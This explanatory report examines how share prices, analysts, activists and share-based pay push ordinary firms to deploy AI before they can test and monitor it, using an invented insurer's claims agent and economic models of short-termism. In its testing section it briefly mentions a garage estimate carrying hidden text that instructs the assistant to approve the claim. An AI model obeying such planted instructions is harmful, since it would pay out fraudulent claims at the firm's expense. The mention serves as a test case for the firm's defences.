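# Capital market pressure on ordinary firms to deploy AI before they can oversee it

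## What is capital market pressure, and what does it take to oversee an AI system?

Capital market pressure is the effect of share prices, analysts, investors and share-based pay on managers' decisions. The term comes up in AI governance because most companies that use AI do not build it. Banks, retailers, insurers and manufacturers buy access to models from a small number of developers, or buy software that contains one, and use it to handle their customers' money and records. These ordinary firms, which use AI in their business but do not develop advanced models for sale, mostly answer to shareholders. Shareholders can see a competitor's AI announcement the morning it comes out, but very little of the testing behind it.

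The worry is that ordinary firms therefore deploy AI before they can check and control it. Banks may be an exception because, unlike retailers, they have for years had government examiners look at how they test their models.

### How a listed company meets its investors

A listed company is one whose shares the public can trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, it must report its results every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), proposed in May, would let companies report twice a year instead. President Trump had called for six-monthly reports so that managers would look further ahead, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). A group of Wharton professors argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual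 Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. As of 24 November 2026, the SEC had not adopted the proposal.

On results day, a company issues a press release, and its senior managers then usually present the figures on an earnings call, according to Practical Law, a reference service for lawyers. The chief executive and finance chief speak first, then take questions from analysts. According to Baruch College's *Earnings*, a library guide, companies hold these calls in the open because of Regulation Fair Disclosure, an August 2000 rule that requires them to give important unpublished information to all investors at once. Transcripts often appear online within six hours. So when an analyst asks what the company is doing with AI, shareholders and competitors can hear the chief executive's answer, and the analyst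 can bring it up again three months later.

Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and recommend shares to those firms' clients. Buy-side analysts work for fund managers and advise only their employer. An analyst's report typically has a forecast of earnings, a recommendation to buy, hold or sell, and a price target, which is the price the analyst expects the share to reach, usually within a year. Investors judge a company's results against the forecasts, so a company that earns $1.00 a share when analysts expected $1.05 has "missed", even if it has never earned more. The SEC warned investors in *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a notice last updated in 2010, that a popular analyst can move a company's share price for a while just by mentioning it, even when nothing about the business has changed. It added that an analyst's employer may be earning fees from the company under review,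 which gives the analyst a reason to favor it.

Managers care about the share price partly because their pay depends on it. *S&P 500 CEO Compensation Growth Slows to Lowest Rate Since 2022* (Batish, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 337, the median chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, received $17.7 million for 2025. The median stock award was $10.9 million. *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (Associated Press, 2026) gives a median salary of $1.3 million. Medians of the parts do not add up to the median of the whole, but most of the pay is in shares. Some awards pay out once the executive has stayed long enough and others only if the company meets set goals, but a higher share price makes both worth more. The figures cover very large companies and chief executives who have been in the job for at least two years, so they do not carry over to a small regional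 insurer.

Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets the pay, and is accountable for how the company controls its risks. An activist shareholder is an investor who buys a stake and campaigns for change, with the threat of putting up rival candidates for the board. Over 90% of the US board seats that activists gained in 2025 came through settlements with companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Shareholder Activism Trends and What to Expect in 2026*. Chief executives also have reason to fear for their own jobs. The same forum's *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) reports that 32 US chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign in 2025, up from the previous record of 27 the year before. That count includes some who would have left anyway.

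AI has entered these campaigns. Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) counted 184 new campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026, the busiest six months on record, and named AI implementation among the issues that activists increasingly raise. Barclays' *US campaigns drive Q1 shareholder activism* reports that the bank's bankers expect activists to press companies to speed up their use of AI. The Barclays claim is a forecast, and neither bank is disinterested. Lazard, for example, sells advice to companies that want to fend off activists. Still, a chief executive who reads these reports will probably want to have some progress on AI to show before anyone asks.

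Capital market pressure works through what managers expect investors to think; nobody orders a manager to deploy a particular system by a particular date. The same investors can also push a firm to drop a wasteful system or adopt a good one that its staff have been ignoring, so the pressure is not inherently bad.

### What ordinary firms deploy

The simplest case is a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about opening hours or policy terms. It uses generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, usually through a large general-purpose model. A wrong answer can mislead a customer and involve the firm in a dispute, but it doesn't change the firm's own books. A tool that drafts letters or summarises files for an employee is similar, provided the employee actually reads the draft.

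An AI agent goes further than a chatbot by carrying out a task in several steps and acting through other software, with limited human direction. It can look up an account, change an address, cancel an order or send a payment. By the time a person sees the mistake, the money may be gone. The same underlying model can power both the chatbot and the agent, and the difference is what the firm has connected it to. A firm can therefore make a system's mistakes serious instead of mild by granting it one more permission, without buying anything new.

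Unlike developers, ordinary firms may also lack access to an AI system's code, data and methods. A supplier may keep these to itself, as the US bank agencies acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the buyer must then judge the product mainly by how it behaves.

### Overseeing one system

Northmere is an invented car insurer, listed on the stock market. It handles 4,000 claims a week with 80 clerks, who can each deal with 50. Its claims assistant began as a tool that read the customer's account and the garage's estimate and drafted a reply for a clerk to send. The managers now want the assistant to settle small claims alone by updating the claims database and releasing the payment, which would make it an agent. It would take over 3,000 of the 4,000 weekly claims.

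To oversee an AI system, somebody in charge has to know that it exists. They may not, because a software supplier can add an AI feature to a product the firm already owns, and employees can paste claims into a public chatbot without telling anyone. The usual remedy is an inventory of every system that records what it does, what data it reads and what it can change. Northmere's entry for the assistant says "drafts letters", which will be wrong once the assistant starts paying people.

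Testing comes before that day. Northmere can run the assistant on several thousand old claims whose proper outcome it already knows and compare the results with what its clerks decided. A good average isn't enough. Even if clerks get 3% of claims wrong and the assistant only 2%, clerks make scattered mistakes, whereas the assistant may make the same mistake every time a claim has a certain feature, and fraudsters will find that feature and use it. So the testers also need awkward cases, such as a policy that lapsed the day before the accident, two claims for one collision, or a garage estimate with hidden text instructing the assistant to approve it. They also need some independence from the people who built or bought the system. This kind of check is called model validation, in which people able to judge a model objectively establish whether it works as intended and where its limits lie.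 Northmere can learn almost nothing about payments from its earlier tests of the letter-drafting tool.

The assistant also needs an owner, one named person who is responsible for it, sets its limits and has the authority to switch it off. At Northmere this would naturally be the head of claims. Without an owner, the claims department tends to assume the IT department is monitoring it, and the IT department tends to assume the supplier is.

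Checking a sample of an AI system's decisions can take weeks to reveal that its error rate has risen. Suppose one reviewer rereads 200 of Northmere's 3,000 automatic settlements each week. At the normal error rate of 2%, the reviewer finds about four bad ones. Then the supplier updates the model and the error rate doubles to 4%. The reviewer should now find about eight, but at the old rate chance alone would produce eight or more in roughly one week out of twenty, so a single bad week proves little. Over four weeks the reviewer should find about 32 instead of 16, which is hard to miss. By then Northmere has settled about 240 extra claims wrongly. More reviewers would shorten the delay. So would automatic alarms on measures such as the average payment, though an alarm catches only the kinds of error its designer thought of.

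Finally, Northmere must be able to stop the assistant and fall back on people. Switching it off is easy, but if the firm has cut its clerks from 80 to 20, enough for the 1,000 claims the assistant doesn't handle, every week without the assistant adds 3,000 claims to a backlog. The head of claims knows this and will hesitate to switch it off. Analysts can see the saving on clerks in the next quarterly results, but the accounts don't show that the firm has lost the ability to fall back on those clerks.

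A firm's oversight capacity is the number and difficulty of AI systems it can test, monitor and correct in a given period with its staff and tools. Suppose Northmere employs three testers for 48 weeks a year, each new system takes one tester six weeks, and every live system then needs two weeks of checking a year. In the first year, the testers can take on 24 systems. In the second year, checking those systems takes 48 of the 144 available weeks, leaving time for 16 new ones. In the third year, there is time for only ten. A firm that launches systems at a constant pace will eventually have more work than its testers can do unless it keeps adding people or better tools. AI can do some of the testing, but somebody then has to check that AI.

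### Who does the work

Large firms usually divide control work into three layers, known as the three lines. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, describes them for banks in *Operational risk* (2026). The first is the business unit, the second is an independent risk function, and the third is independent assurance, usually internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the auditors' professional association, reissued a version for all kinds of organisations in its *Statements of Position* on 8 July 2026.

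At Northmere the claims department is the first line. It runs the assistant, owns the risk and does the everyday checks. The second line is a risk team outside the department that forms its own view of the assistant and can dispute the department's. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the second line's role as expertise, monitoring and challenge in support of management. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the other two did their jobs, without testing the assistant again. It reports to the board so that the head of claims can't suppress its findings.

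The scheme depends on the second and third lines having enough people and standing to challenge the first. The Basel Committee asks banks to give every line an adequate budget, tools and staff, and requires the first line to report when it lacks them. Outside regulated industries, a firm can choose how much of this to have, and the IIA notes that not every organisation has to have internal audit. Even in a well-designed scheme, all three lines work for the same chief executive or board, and these are the people investors are pressing.

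### Supervision and the risks it deals with

Prudential supervision is government oversight meant to keep banks and insurers solvent and soundly run. The SEC is concerned with whether a listed company told its investors the truth about its AI, while a prudential supervisor is concerned with whether the AI could damage the bank or its customers, and can send in examiners. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) shares the supervision of banks with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The states supervise insurers, so Northmere would have a state supervisor. At the end of 2023 the NAIC, the association of US insurance commissioners, published a model bulletin under which insurers should keep a written programme for their AI systems, scaled to the risk. According to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*,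 24 states had adopted it. Retailers and manufacturers have no prudential supervisor.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee's definition, in the text it published on 1 January 2026, includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Northmere's wrongly paid claims are operational losses, and so is the cost of a lawsuit over wrongly refused ones. The danger of falling behind a rival that adopted AI earlier is a strategic risk, so the definition excludes it, although the Committee asks banks to consider such risks where appropriate. A manager who argues for a quick launch and a risk officer who argues for a slow one may therefore both be talking about real risks, but the risk officer's job is built around operational risk.

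Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. For example, a program that accurately estimates repair costs for family cars becomes a source of model risk when someone uses it for delivery vans. Bank supervisors issued written guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance covers statistical models and conventional AI but not generative AI or AI agents, so it would not cover Northmere's assistant even if Northmere were a bank.

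### Two claims

The first claim is that capital market pressure makes ordinary firms deploy AI faster than their oversight capacity grows. For this to be true, investors must reward deployment, or the announcement of it, more than they punish weak control. Managers must respond by deploying working systems, not just by talking about AI on earnings calls. And the people who check those systems must be unable to keep up. Firms may also be hurrying for reasons that have little to do with shareholders, such as falling software prices or a competitor's cheaper service. If so, we would expect unlisted companies to be hurrying just as much.

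The second claim is that rules of the kind bank supervisors apply can slow deployment to a pace the firm can control. Showing that banks move more cautiously than retailers would not establish this, because banks had large risk departments long before generative AI, they hold other people's savings, and some of them run on old computer systems that would slow any project. The rules would also have to slow most the systems that most need testing. A rule that held up Northmere's letter-drafting tool for as long as its payment agent would take up testers' time on the system that needed it least.

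## Why would a manager deploy AI sooner than is good for the firm?

Suppose a large retailer has built an AI agent that can issue refunds and change orders, and could launch it tomorrow. Waiting six months to build controls would cost $8 million in testers' salaries and delayed savings. The controls would remove a 10% chance of a $200 million failure, such as a refund fraud that runs for weeks before anyone notices. Removing that risk is worth $20 million on average, so waiting would gain the firm a net $12 million.

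Investors can't see any of this. They see a competitor launch while the retailer holds back, read the delay as weakness, and temporarily mark the firm down by $50 million. Suppose the manager puts weight a on today's share price and 1 − a on the firm's long-run value. Waiting is then worth 12(1 − a) to the manager and costs 50a, so the manager waits only if a is below 12/62, or about 0.19. A manager who puts a fifth of the weight on today's price therefore launches at once, and in nine cases out of ten nothing goes wrong.

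The example uses invented numbers. It also assumes that the manager cares about a price drop that will reverse, and that investors punish a decision that makes the firm more valuable. Both assumptions are odd, but economists had explanations for them long before generative AI.

### When investors are not fooled

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), Stein argued that managers who care about the share price may act against the firm's long-run interest even when investors are fully rational. The economist Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that such managers would serve that interest because they can't keep fooling the market. By Jensen's reasoning, investors know that managers like to look good and would see through a hasty AI launch, so managers would not bother with one.

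In Stein's model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors treat a good year as partly a sign of more good years. The manager can also raise this year's earnings in ways that lower next year's, such as spending less on looking after clients. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year's earnings at a high interest rate. Investors see total earnings but not how much the manager borrowed.

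Investors assume that managers borrow a certain amount from future earnings, and they subtract it from the earnings a firm reports. If they assumed no borrowing, every manager would be tempted to borrow, since an extra dollar of earnings now raises the forecasts for all later years. A manager who stops borrowing reports lower earnings, but investors still subtract the usual amount, so the firm looks worse than it is. Managers therefore keep borrowing even though it fools nobody. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would prefer no borrowing and no subtracting, but managers would start borrowing again as soon as investors stopped subtracting.

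Stein also works out how far the manager goes. With a as the weight on today's price, the last dollar borrowed costs the firm this much next year:

c′ = (1 + r)/(1 − a) × (1 + a × s/r)

Here r is the yearly return that shareholders require, and s is the amount by which an extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' earnings forecast for each later year. If a is zero, the cost is the fair rate, 1 + r, and the firm loses nothing. If r is 10%, s is 0.5 and a is 0.1, an extra dollar of earnings adds $5 to the firm's market value, and the manager will give up as much as $1.83 next year to report it. The firm loses whatever the manager gives up beyond $1.10.

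Skipping the retailer's controls is a loan of this kind. It saves $8 million now and costs an average of $20 million later, or $2.50 for each dollar saved. With the same r and s, a manager skips the controls once a exceeds 0.175. The manager's wish to report good earnings is enough to cause this, even if investors have no opinion about AI.

The argument applies only to spending that investors can't identify. Stein says that a new factory is easy to identify, and that managers are least likely to sacrifice plant and equipment. Testing an AI agent is much more like looking after clients, which investors can't easily see. They learn about the launch from a press release, the earnings call and perhaps lower staff costs. But the testers' salaries are part of operating expenses, where an analyst can't tell a good testing team from an overstaffed office, and investors don't see the incidents that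 the controls prevent. The retailer could tell investors why it is waiting, but a retailer whose agent didn't work could give the same explanation, so investors couldn't rely on it.

Stein gives one case in which a change in accounting rules seems to have changed spending. Analog Devices, a chip maker, financed small technology firms through a subsidiary. Those firms' losses did not appear on Analog's income statement until 1985, when a new accounting standard required the company to include them. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987, while research inside the company kept growing. The case is suggestive, but it covers only one company, and Stein wanted a broader study to find out whether it was typical.

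### Following the first firm to move

A manager may also deploy AI because other managers have. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputation in the job market will sometimes ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments, which is rational for them but wasteful for society.

In another invented example, half of all managers are good judges and half are poor ones, and nobody knows who is which, including the managers. Good judges who study the same question reach the same view, while poor judges choose at random. Two retailers consider AI agents, and the first launches. If the second launches too, an observer who assumes each manager followed their own judgment raises the chance that the second manager is a good judge from 50% to 60%. If the second holds back, at least one of the managers must be a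 poor judge, and the chance falls to 33%. So the second manager may launch even after a pilot that went badly. If both agents then fail, the two managers share the blame. Once observers realise that everybody copies, copying no longer improves a manager's reputation, but holding back can still harm it.

Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would herd only if good judges tended to agree with each other. In a published comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding arises in the same model without this agreement, except in degenerate cases. Herding still arises because observers also judge managers by whether they turn out to be right, and the first manager's decision is evidence about what is right.

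Managers may also copy competitors for better reasons. A competitor's launch can carry real information about whether the technology works, and Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) use this kind of learning to explain why new technologies have often brought investment booms that ended in downturns. Firms may also deploy at the same time without copying each other, since a model that gets cheaper for one retailer gets cheaper for all of them. These cases look much the same from outside. Managers at family-owned firms also have reputations to protect, so herding for that reason can happen at firms without publicly traded shares.

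### When investors do get it wrong

Stein assumes that investors make no systematic mistakes. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, study what managers do when investors overvalue a certain kind of investment. The overvaluation fades with time, but some shareholders will need to sell before then, at the inflated price. A manager acting for these shareholders will put money into whatever investors overvalue, even at a loss, because the inflated price more than makes up for the loss. Polk and Sapienza call this catering.

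In the model, the manager keeps investing until the last dollar brings in only 1/γ dollars of true value, where γ = 1 + αq/(q + p), α is the overvaluation, q is the rate at which shareholders need to sell, and p is the rate at which the overvaluation fades. If investors overvalue the firm by 20% and the two rates are equal, γ is 1.1 and the last dollar brings in 91 cents. If no shareholder has to sell early, q is zero and the waste disappears. In this model, the retailer's $50 million would be a premium that competitors enjoy and it misses by waiting. Its existing shareholders might well want the early launch, and the people who buy their shares would pay for it.

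Polk and Sapienza tested whether US companies invested more when their shares were overpriced, using data from 1963 to 2000. Mispricing can't be observed directly, so they used the part of a company's earnings that comes from unusual accounting adjustments rather than cash. Shares in companies with a lot of it tend to do badly later, which suggests that investors had overpriced them. A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure went with extra investment of about 2% of the firm's capital, or 7% of average investment. Overpriced firms can also fund investment by selling new shares, but the effect was still 5% of average investment among firms that hadn't sold any. The effect was roughly 50% stronger where shares changed hands quickly and almost twice as strong in research-heavy firms, which are harder to value.

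This is decent evidence that catering exists, though Polk and Sapienza concede that what looks like mispricing could be a reward for some risk they failed to measure. AI agents are probably at least as hard for outsiders to value as research projects, but Polk and Sapienza studied spending on plant and equipment, so applying their findings to agents is an analogy.

### Work that nobody measures

Investors' wishes often reach the people who run the launch in the form of a target. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how targets affect people with several tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drop curiosity and writing and drill the tested skills. Another is a factory worker who is paid per item and neglects the machine.

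In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them well and others badly or not at all. Raising the pay for one task draws attention away from the rest, even if the employer values them all. So the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for the worker's time. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

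Northmere, the invented insurer, could pay its head of claims a bonus for every thousand claims the assistant settles. The weekly report shows how many claims the assistant settled, but not whether anyone tested it on a garage estimate containing hidden instructions. Even a careful head of claims could neglect that testing when busy.

Weakening the bonus would help. So would moving the testing to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. They also note that an employer can restrict what people do where it can't measure how well they do it. Giving a separate risk team the power to block a launch applies both ideas. But the chief executive sets that team's budget, and chief executives of large companies are paid mostly in shares, so the same problem arises at their level.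 Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as the same kind of problem, and suggest that investors change which of the two they stress. If investors are now stressing AI, a firm has less attention left for whatever they aren't asking about.

### Doesn't short-termism reduce investment?

Much of the research finds that short-term pressure on managers usually reduces long-term investment. Terry (2022), for example, finds that it reduces research and development, and that US growth is meaningfully lower as a result. Adopting AI costs money now and pays off later, so the same pressure should slow it down.

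Bebchuk and Stole (1993) showed that a manager who cares about the short-term share price invests too little if investors can't see how much the firm invests. If investors can see the amount but not how productive it is, the manager invests too much, because a large investment looks like a sign of good prospects. Investors can see an AI launch without knowing how productive it will be, but they can't see how much the firm spends on controls. Bebchuk and Stole wrote about long-run projects in general, but their result implies that a manager could overspend on launches and underspend on testing in the same year.

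This reply is incomplete, because US companies report research spending separately and Terry still finds that they cut it. Visibility evidently doesn't protect a project that lowers this year's earnings. Many AI launches escape such cuts because the firm rents the model instead of building it and expects savings soon. But the same pressure would probably delay the slow and expensive parts of AI adoption, such as replacing the old order system that the retailer's agent has to work through. The new agent would then run on top of an old system, making it harder to oversee.

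Investors who trade often are not the whole cause of the problem. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains, a trader who sells next month still gains from a modernisation that pays off in ten years, provided the share price rises when the news comes out. But controls seldom make news, so the share price is less likely to rise when a firm invests in them.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

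The retailer's manager waits if a is below the gain from waiting divided by the sum of the gain and the markdown. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Gain from waiting | Temporary markdown | Manager waits if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $50 million | 0.19 |
| Controls remove a 5% chance of failure | $2 million | $50 million | 0.04 |
| Controls remove a 15% chance | $22 million | $50 million | 0.31 |
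| Failure would cost $400 million | $32 million | $50 million | 0.39 |
| Waiting costs $16 million | $4 million | $50 million | 0.07 |
| Markdown is $20 million | $12 million | $20 million | 0.38 |
| Markdown is $100 million | $12 million | $100 million | 0.11 |

The cost of waiting is the easiest input to estimate because it is mostly payroll and postponed savings. The chance of failure is much harder to estimate because firms have little experience of AI agents going wrong on this scale. If the controls remove a 4% chance of failure instead of a 10% chance, waiting gains nothing, and hardly any retailer could tell the two apart before launch. A manager who wants to launch can therefore sincerely believe the lower figure.

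The weight a is also hard to determine. Stein interprets it in several ways, including as the chance of a takeover that would force the manager to sell at the current price, the need to issue new shares, and pay that follows the price. It seems to vary with a country's institutions. Stein cites a survey of about 500 US and Japanese companies, published in 1985, in which US executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. A chief executive whose shares pay out over several years may have a fairly low a in a quiet year and a much higher one when an activist investor appears.

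Researchers can measure how share prices react to AI announcements, but a firm that quietly waits announces nothing, so they have less evidence on whether investors mark down firms that delay.

### Managers who would rather wait

The argument so far has assumed that a manager left alone does the right thing, which is generous. Jensen thought that investors' pressure was useful discipline and that managers who complained about it mostly wanted to be left in peace. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied what managers do when that pressure drops. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law protected companies incorporated in that state, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company that Delaware's new law protected and the other by a company incorporated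 in California without that protection.

In the protected plants, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that these managers preferred to avoid difficult decisions and weren't trying to build empires. Deploying AI involves many such decisions, like cutting jobs and reorganising departments.

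Pressure could help if the retailer's controls would remove only a 2% chance of the $200 million failure. Waiting would then cost $8 million to save an expected $4 million, so the firm should launch. A manager who dreads the upheaval may wait anyway and call it prudence, and the threat of a markdown by investors pushes this manager to launch. But investors can't tell whether the controls remove a 2% chance or a 10% chance, so they push equally hard in both cases. Even afterwards, the accounts give little evidence of which it was. Stein makes this point about leveraged buyouts, in which firms cut both costs and investment. Profit margins rise whether the firms cut waste or good projects.

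The evidence for the quiet life is also weaker than it once looked. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods to the takeover laws and found little evidence that they had any consistent effect on companies. Lawyers had reason to expect this, because courts had already allowed the "poison pill", which dilutes a hostile bidder's stake, so the laws added little protection. Baker notes that other researchers still think the laws made some difference. Some managers surely put off useful change, but the takeover laws are no longer a reliable way to measure how many.

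Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that operating performance fell after the same laws in industries with little competition, but found no significant effect in competitive ones. Baker's doubts apply here too, but it is plausible that a manager with strong competitors can't settle into a quiet life, whatever shareholders do.

Competitors can also make a firm hurry, even without pressure from investors. Suppose a rival's agent pays refunds in seconds, and a six-month delay would cost the retailer $15 million in profit from customers who leave for good. Waiting now loses $3 million instead of gaining $12 million, so even a manager who ignores the share price would launch. This product market pressure changes what the firm is actually worth, while capital market pressure works through the price investors put on the firm in the meantime.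 The two are easy to confuse because investors who expect customers to leave will value the firm lower, and that part of the drop in price is justified.

A launch forced by product market pressure may be right for the retailer and still bad for other people, since the $200 million includes only the firm's own losses, not its customers' unrecovered losses. It may also do the industry no good, because if every retailer launches early to keep its customers, they may all end up with the customers they started with and a 10% chance of failure each. A family-owned retailer would face the same $15 million loss as a listed one, but not the $50 million markdown.

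## Do share prices reward firms for announcing AI?

The manager of the hypothetical retailer launches early to avoid a $50 million markdown in the firm's market value. Researchers can rarely observe such markdowns directly, so they have studied firms that say they use AI and firms whose shares move when AI improves. Most of this work dates from 2026.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved around an announcement beyond what the wider market explains. Suppose a bank announces an AI agent on a Tuesday. Over the previous several months, its shares usually moved 1.2% when the market moved 1%. From Monday to Wednesday, the market rises 1% and the bank's shares rise 3%. The market accounts for 1.2 points, and the remaining 1.8 points are the abnormal return. The researcher then averages this figure over many firms, so that news unrelated to AI roughly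 cancels out.

Small share-price reactions are hard to detect. For a retailer worth $10 billion, a $50 million loss in market value is a 0.5% fall. If its daily returns typically differ by 2 percentage points from what market movements predict, the difference over three days is typically about 3.5 points, and a study would need roughly 200 such announcements to distinguish a 0.5% reaction from chance. A study of 30 firms can detect only much larger reactions.

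The researcher also has to choose the window, the days over which to measure the price reaction. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses had circulated. A three-day window around the release would have missed most of the reaction. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out, prices moved almost at once. Both periods also contained plenty of other market news, and a longer window includes more of it. Firms add to the problem by choosing when to announce news. If a retailer announces its AI agent on the same call as a strong quarter, the share price reaction combines the two.

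### Adoption and valuation in the S&P 500

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, avoid the problem of windows by studying yearly valuations. They searched the annual reports of 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025 for paragraphs on AI, and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each firm in each year from 1 to 5:

1. The firm shows no sign of using AI.
2. It is exploring AI or building the capacity to use it.
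3. It uses AI in particular products or operations but doesn't yet stress the financial effect. Yu and colleagues label this the pilot stage.
4. It uses AI in production and expects savings or revenue from it.
5. AI is central to its strategy and runs through the whole business.

For 2024, the insurer Everest scored 1 because it mentioned AI only as a source of new regulation. Best Buy, which was training employees in AI, scored 2, and FedEx scored 4.

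In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Two-thirds of these were technology companies. Among ordinary firms, the pilot stage was much more common:

| Sector, 2025 | 1: No mention | 2: Exploration | 3: Pilot | 4: In production | 5: Deep integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Banks | 8% | 0% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Insurance | 4% | 26% | 61% | 9% | 0% |
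| Retailing | 24% | 12% | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Capital goods (machinery and equipment) | 24% | 18% | 51% | 4% | 2% |
| Energy | 55% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 5% |

The percentages look more exact than they are because the index contains few firms in some sectors. For example, the 8% of banks at level 4 represents one bank.

Yu and colleagues then compared these scores with Tobin's Q, which they calculate as a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A high Q can mean that investors expect growth or that they have overpriced the shares.

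Outside the technology sector, firms at level 5 had a Q roughly one and a half times that of firms at level 1. But successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so Yu and colleagues also compared each firm with itself in other years. By that comparison, ordinary firms' Q at levels 2, 3 and 4 did not differ significantly from their Q at level 1, and at level 5 it was more than a fifth lower. Much of this drop comes from two companies, Align Technology, which sells to dentists, and Paycom, which makes payroll software. Both lost value for other reasons while they were adopting AI. Without them the gap shrinks to about 13%, and it disappears when firms are compared with others in the same sector and year.

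Technology companies, by contrast, had a Q around 15% higher at each level above 1 than when they were at level 1. Most of that advantage fades in comparisons within the same sector and year, so investors seem to have marked up the whole sector when AI took off, with little regard for which firms were using it. Yu and colleagues suspect that the link exists partly because highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI.

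This is weak evidence that investors reward banks or retailers for adopting AI. Nearly all of these firms are at levels 1 to 4, where Yu and colleagues found no reward, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. In the comparison within sectors, the pilot stage was associated with a Q about 2% higher, with a margin of error from a 3% loss to a 6% gain. The study would not detect the retailer's 0.5% markdown, or a jump in the share price that faded before the end of the year.

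The scores also depend on what firms write in their annual reports. US law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, which makes them better evidence than press releases. Industry averages of the scores agree fairly well with a Census Bureau survey of AI use (a correlation of 0.76).

### Firms that gain without announcing anything

Investors may reward a firm for being in a business that benefits when AI improves, regardless of what it has announced. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured this with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) from January 2024 to April 2026.

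Borri and colleagues built a weekly index of growth in AI use and sorted companies into five groups by how closely their shares moved with it. The most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.604% a week, which would be about 31% a year before compounding. The gap was still 0.541% a week after they removed the effect of each firm's industry, so it didn't come only from technology shares.

Borri and colleagues also ran an event study of model releases by the leading developers. The most exposed firms beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After the researchers adjusted for well-known patterns in share returns, the difference fell to 0.9% and was only marginally significant. They cite a similar earlier result by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that firms whose employees do work exposed to AI outperformed other firms by about 5% after the launch of ChatGPT.

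These are large numbers, and retail was the industry with the most positive exposure. But exposure here only means that the share price rises when AI use grows. A retailer could score high without having launched anything, perhaps because investors expect it to benefit in five years. The period was also short and unusual, as Borri and colleagues acknowledge, and OpenRouter's users probably include too many software developers to be representative. The study is good evidence that investors have been sorting firms into winners and losers from AI, but it doesn't show whether a launch would move a firm from one group to the other.

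### Punishment for firms that look vulnerable

Fear of being among the losers may push managers harder than hope of a reward. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was promoting its Claude Code tool as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still rely on. IBM, which earns money from such systems, then had its steepest one-day share price fall since 2000, according to a Reuters headline that Gong cites.

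Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied the share returns of 31 companies around this and two related pieces of news. Eight were vendors that maintain or modernise old systems, such as IBM and Accenture. Sixteen were banks, insurers and payments companies that use such systems. The benchmark was the average return of the other seven, which were software and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft. Gong used about 100 earlier trading days to estimate how each firm's shares normally moved.

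| Event in 2026 | Vendors, three-day abnormal return | Financial users, three-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic event on using Claude Code for client services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: press coverage of the COBOL news | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

On average, banks' shares lagged the benchmark every time, even though banks should gain if AI makes it cheaper to replace old systems. Gong suggests that by March investors had shifted their attention from what the tools could do to how much trouble firms would have reorganising around them.

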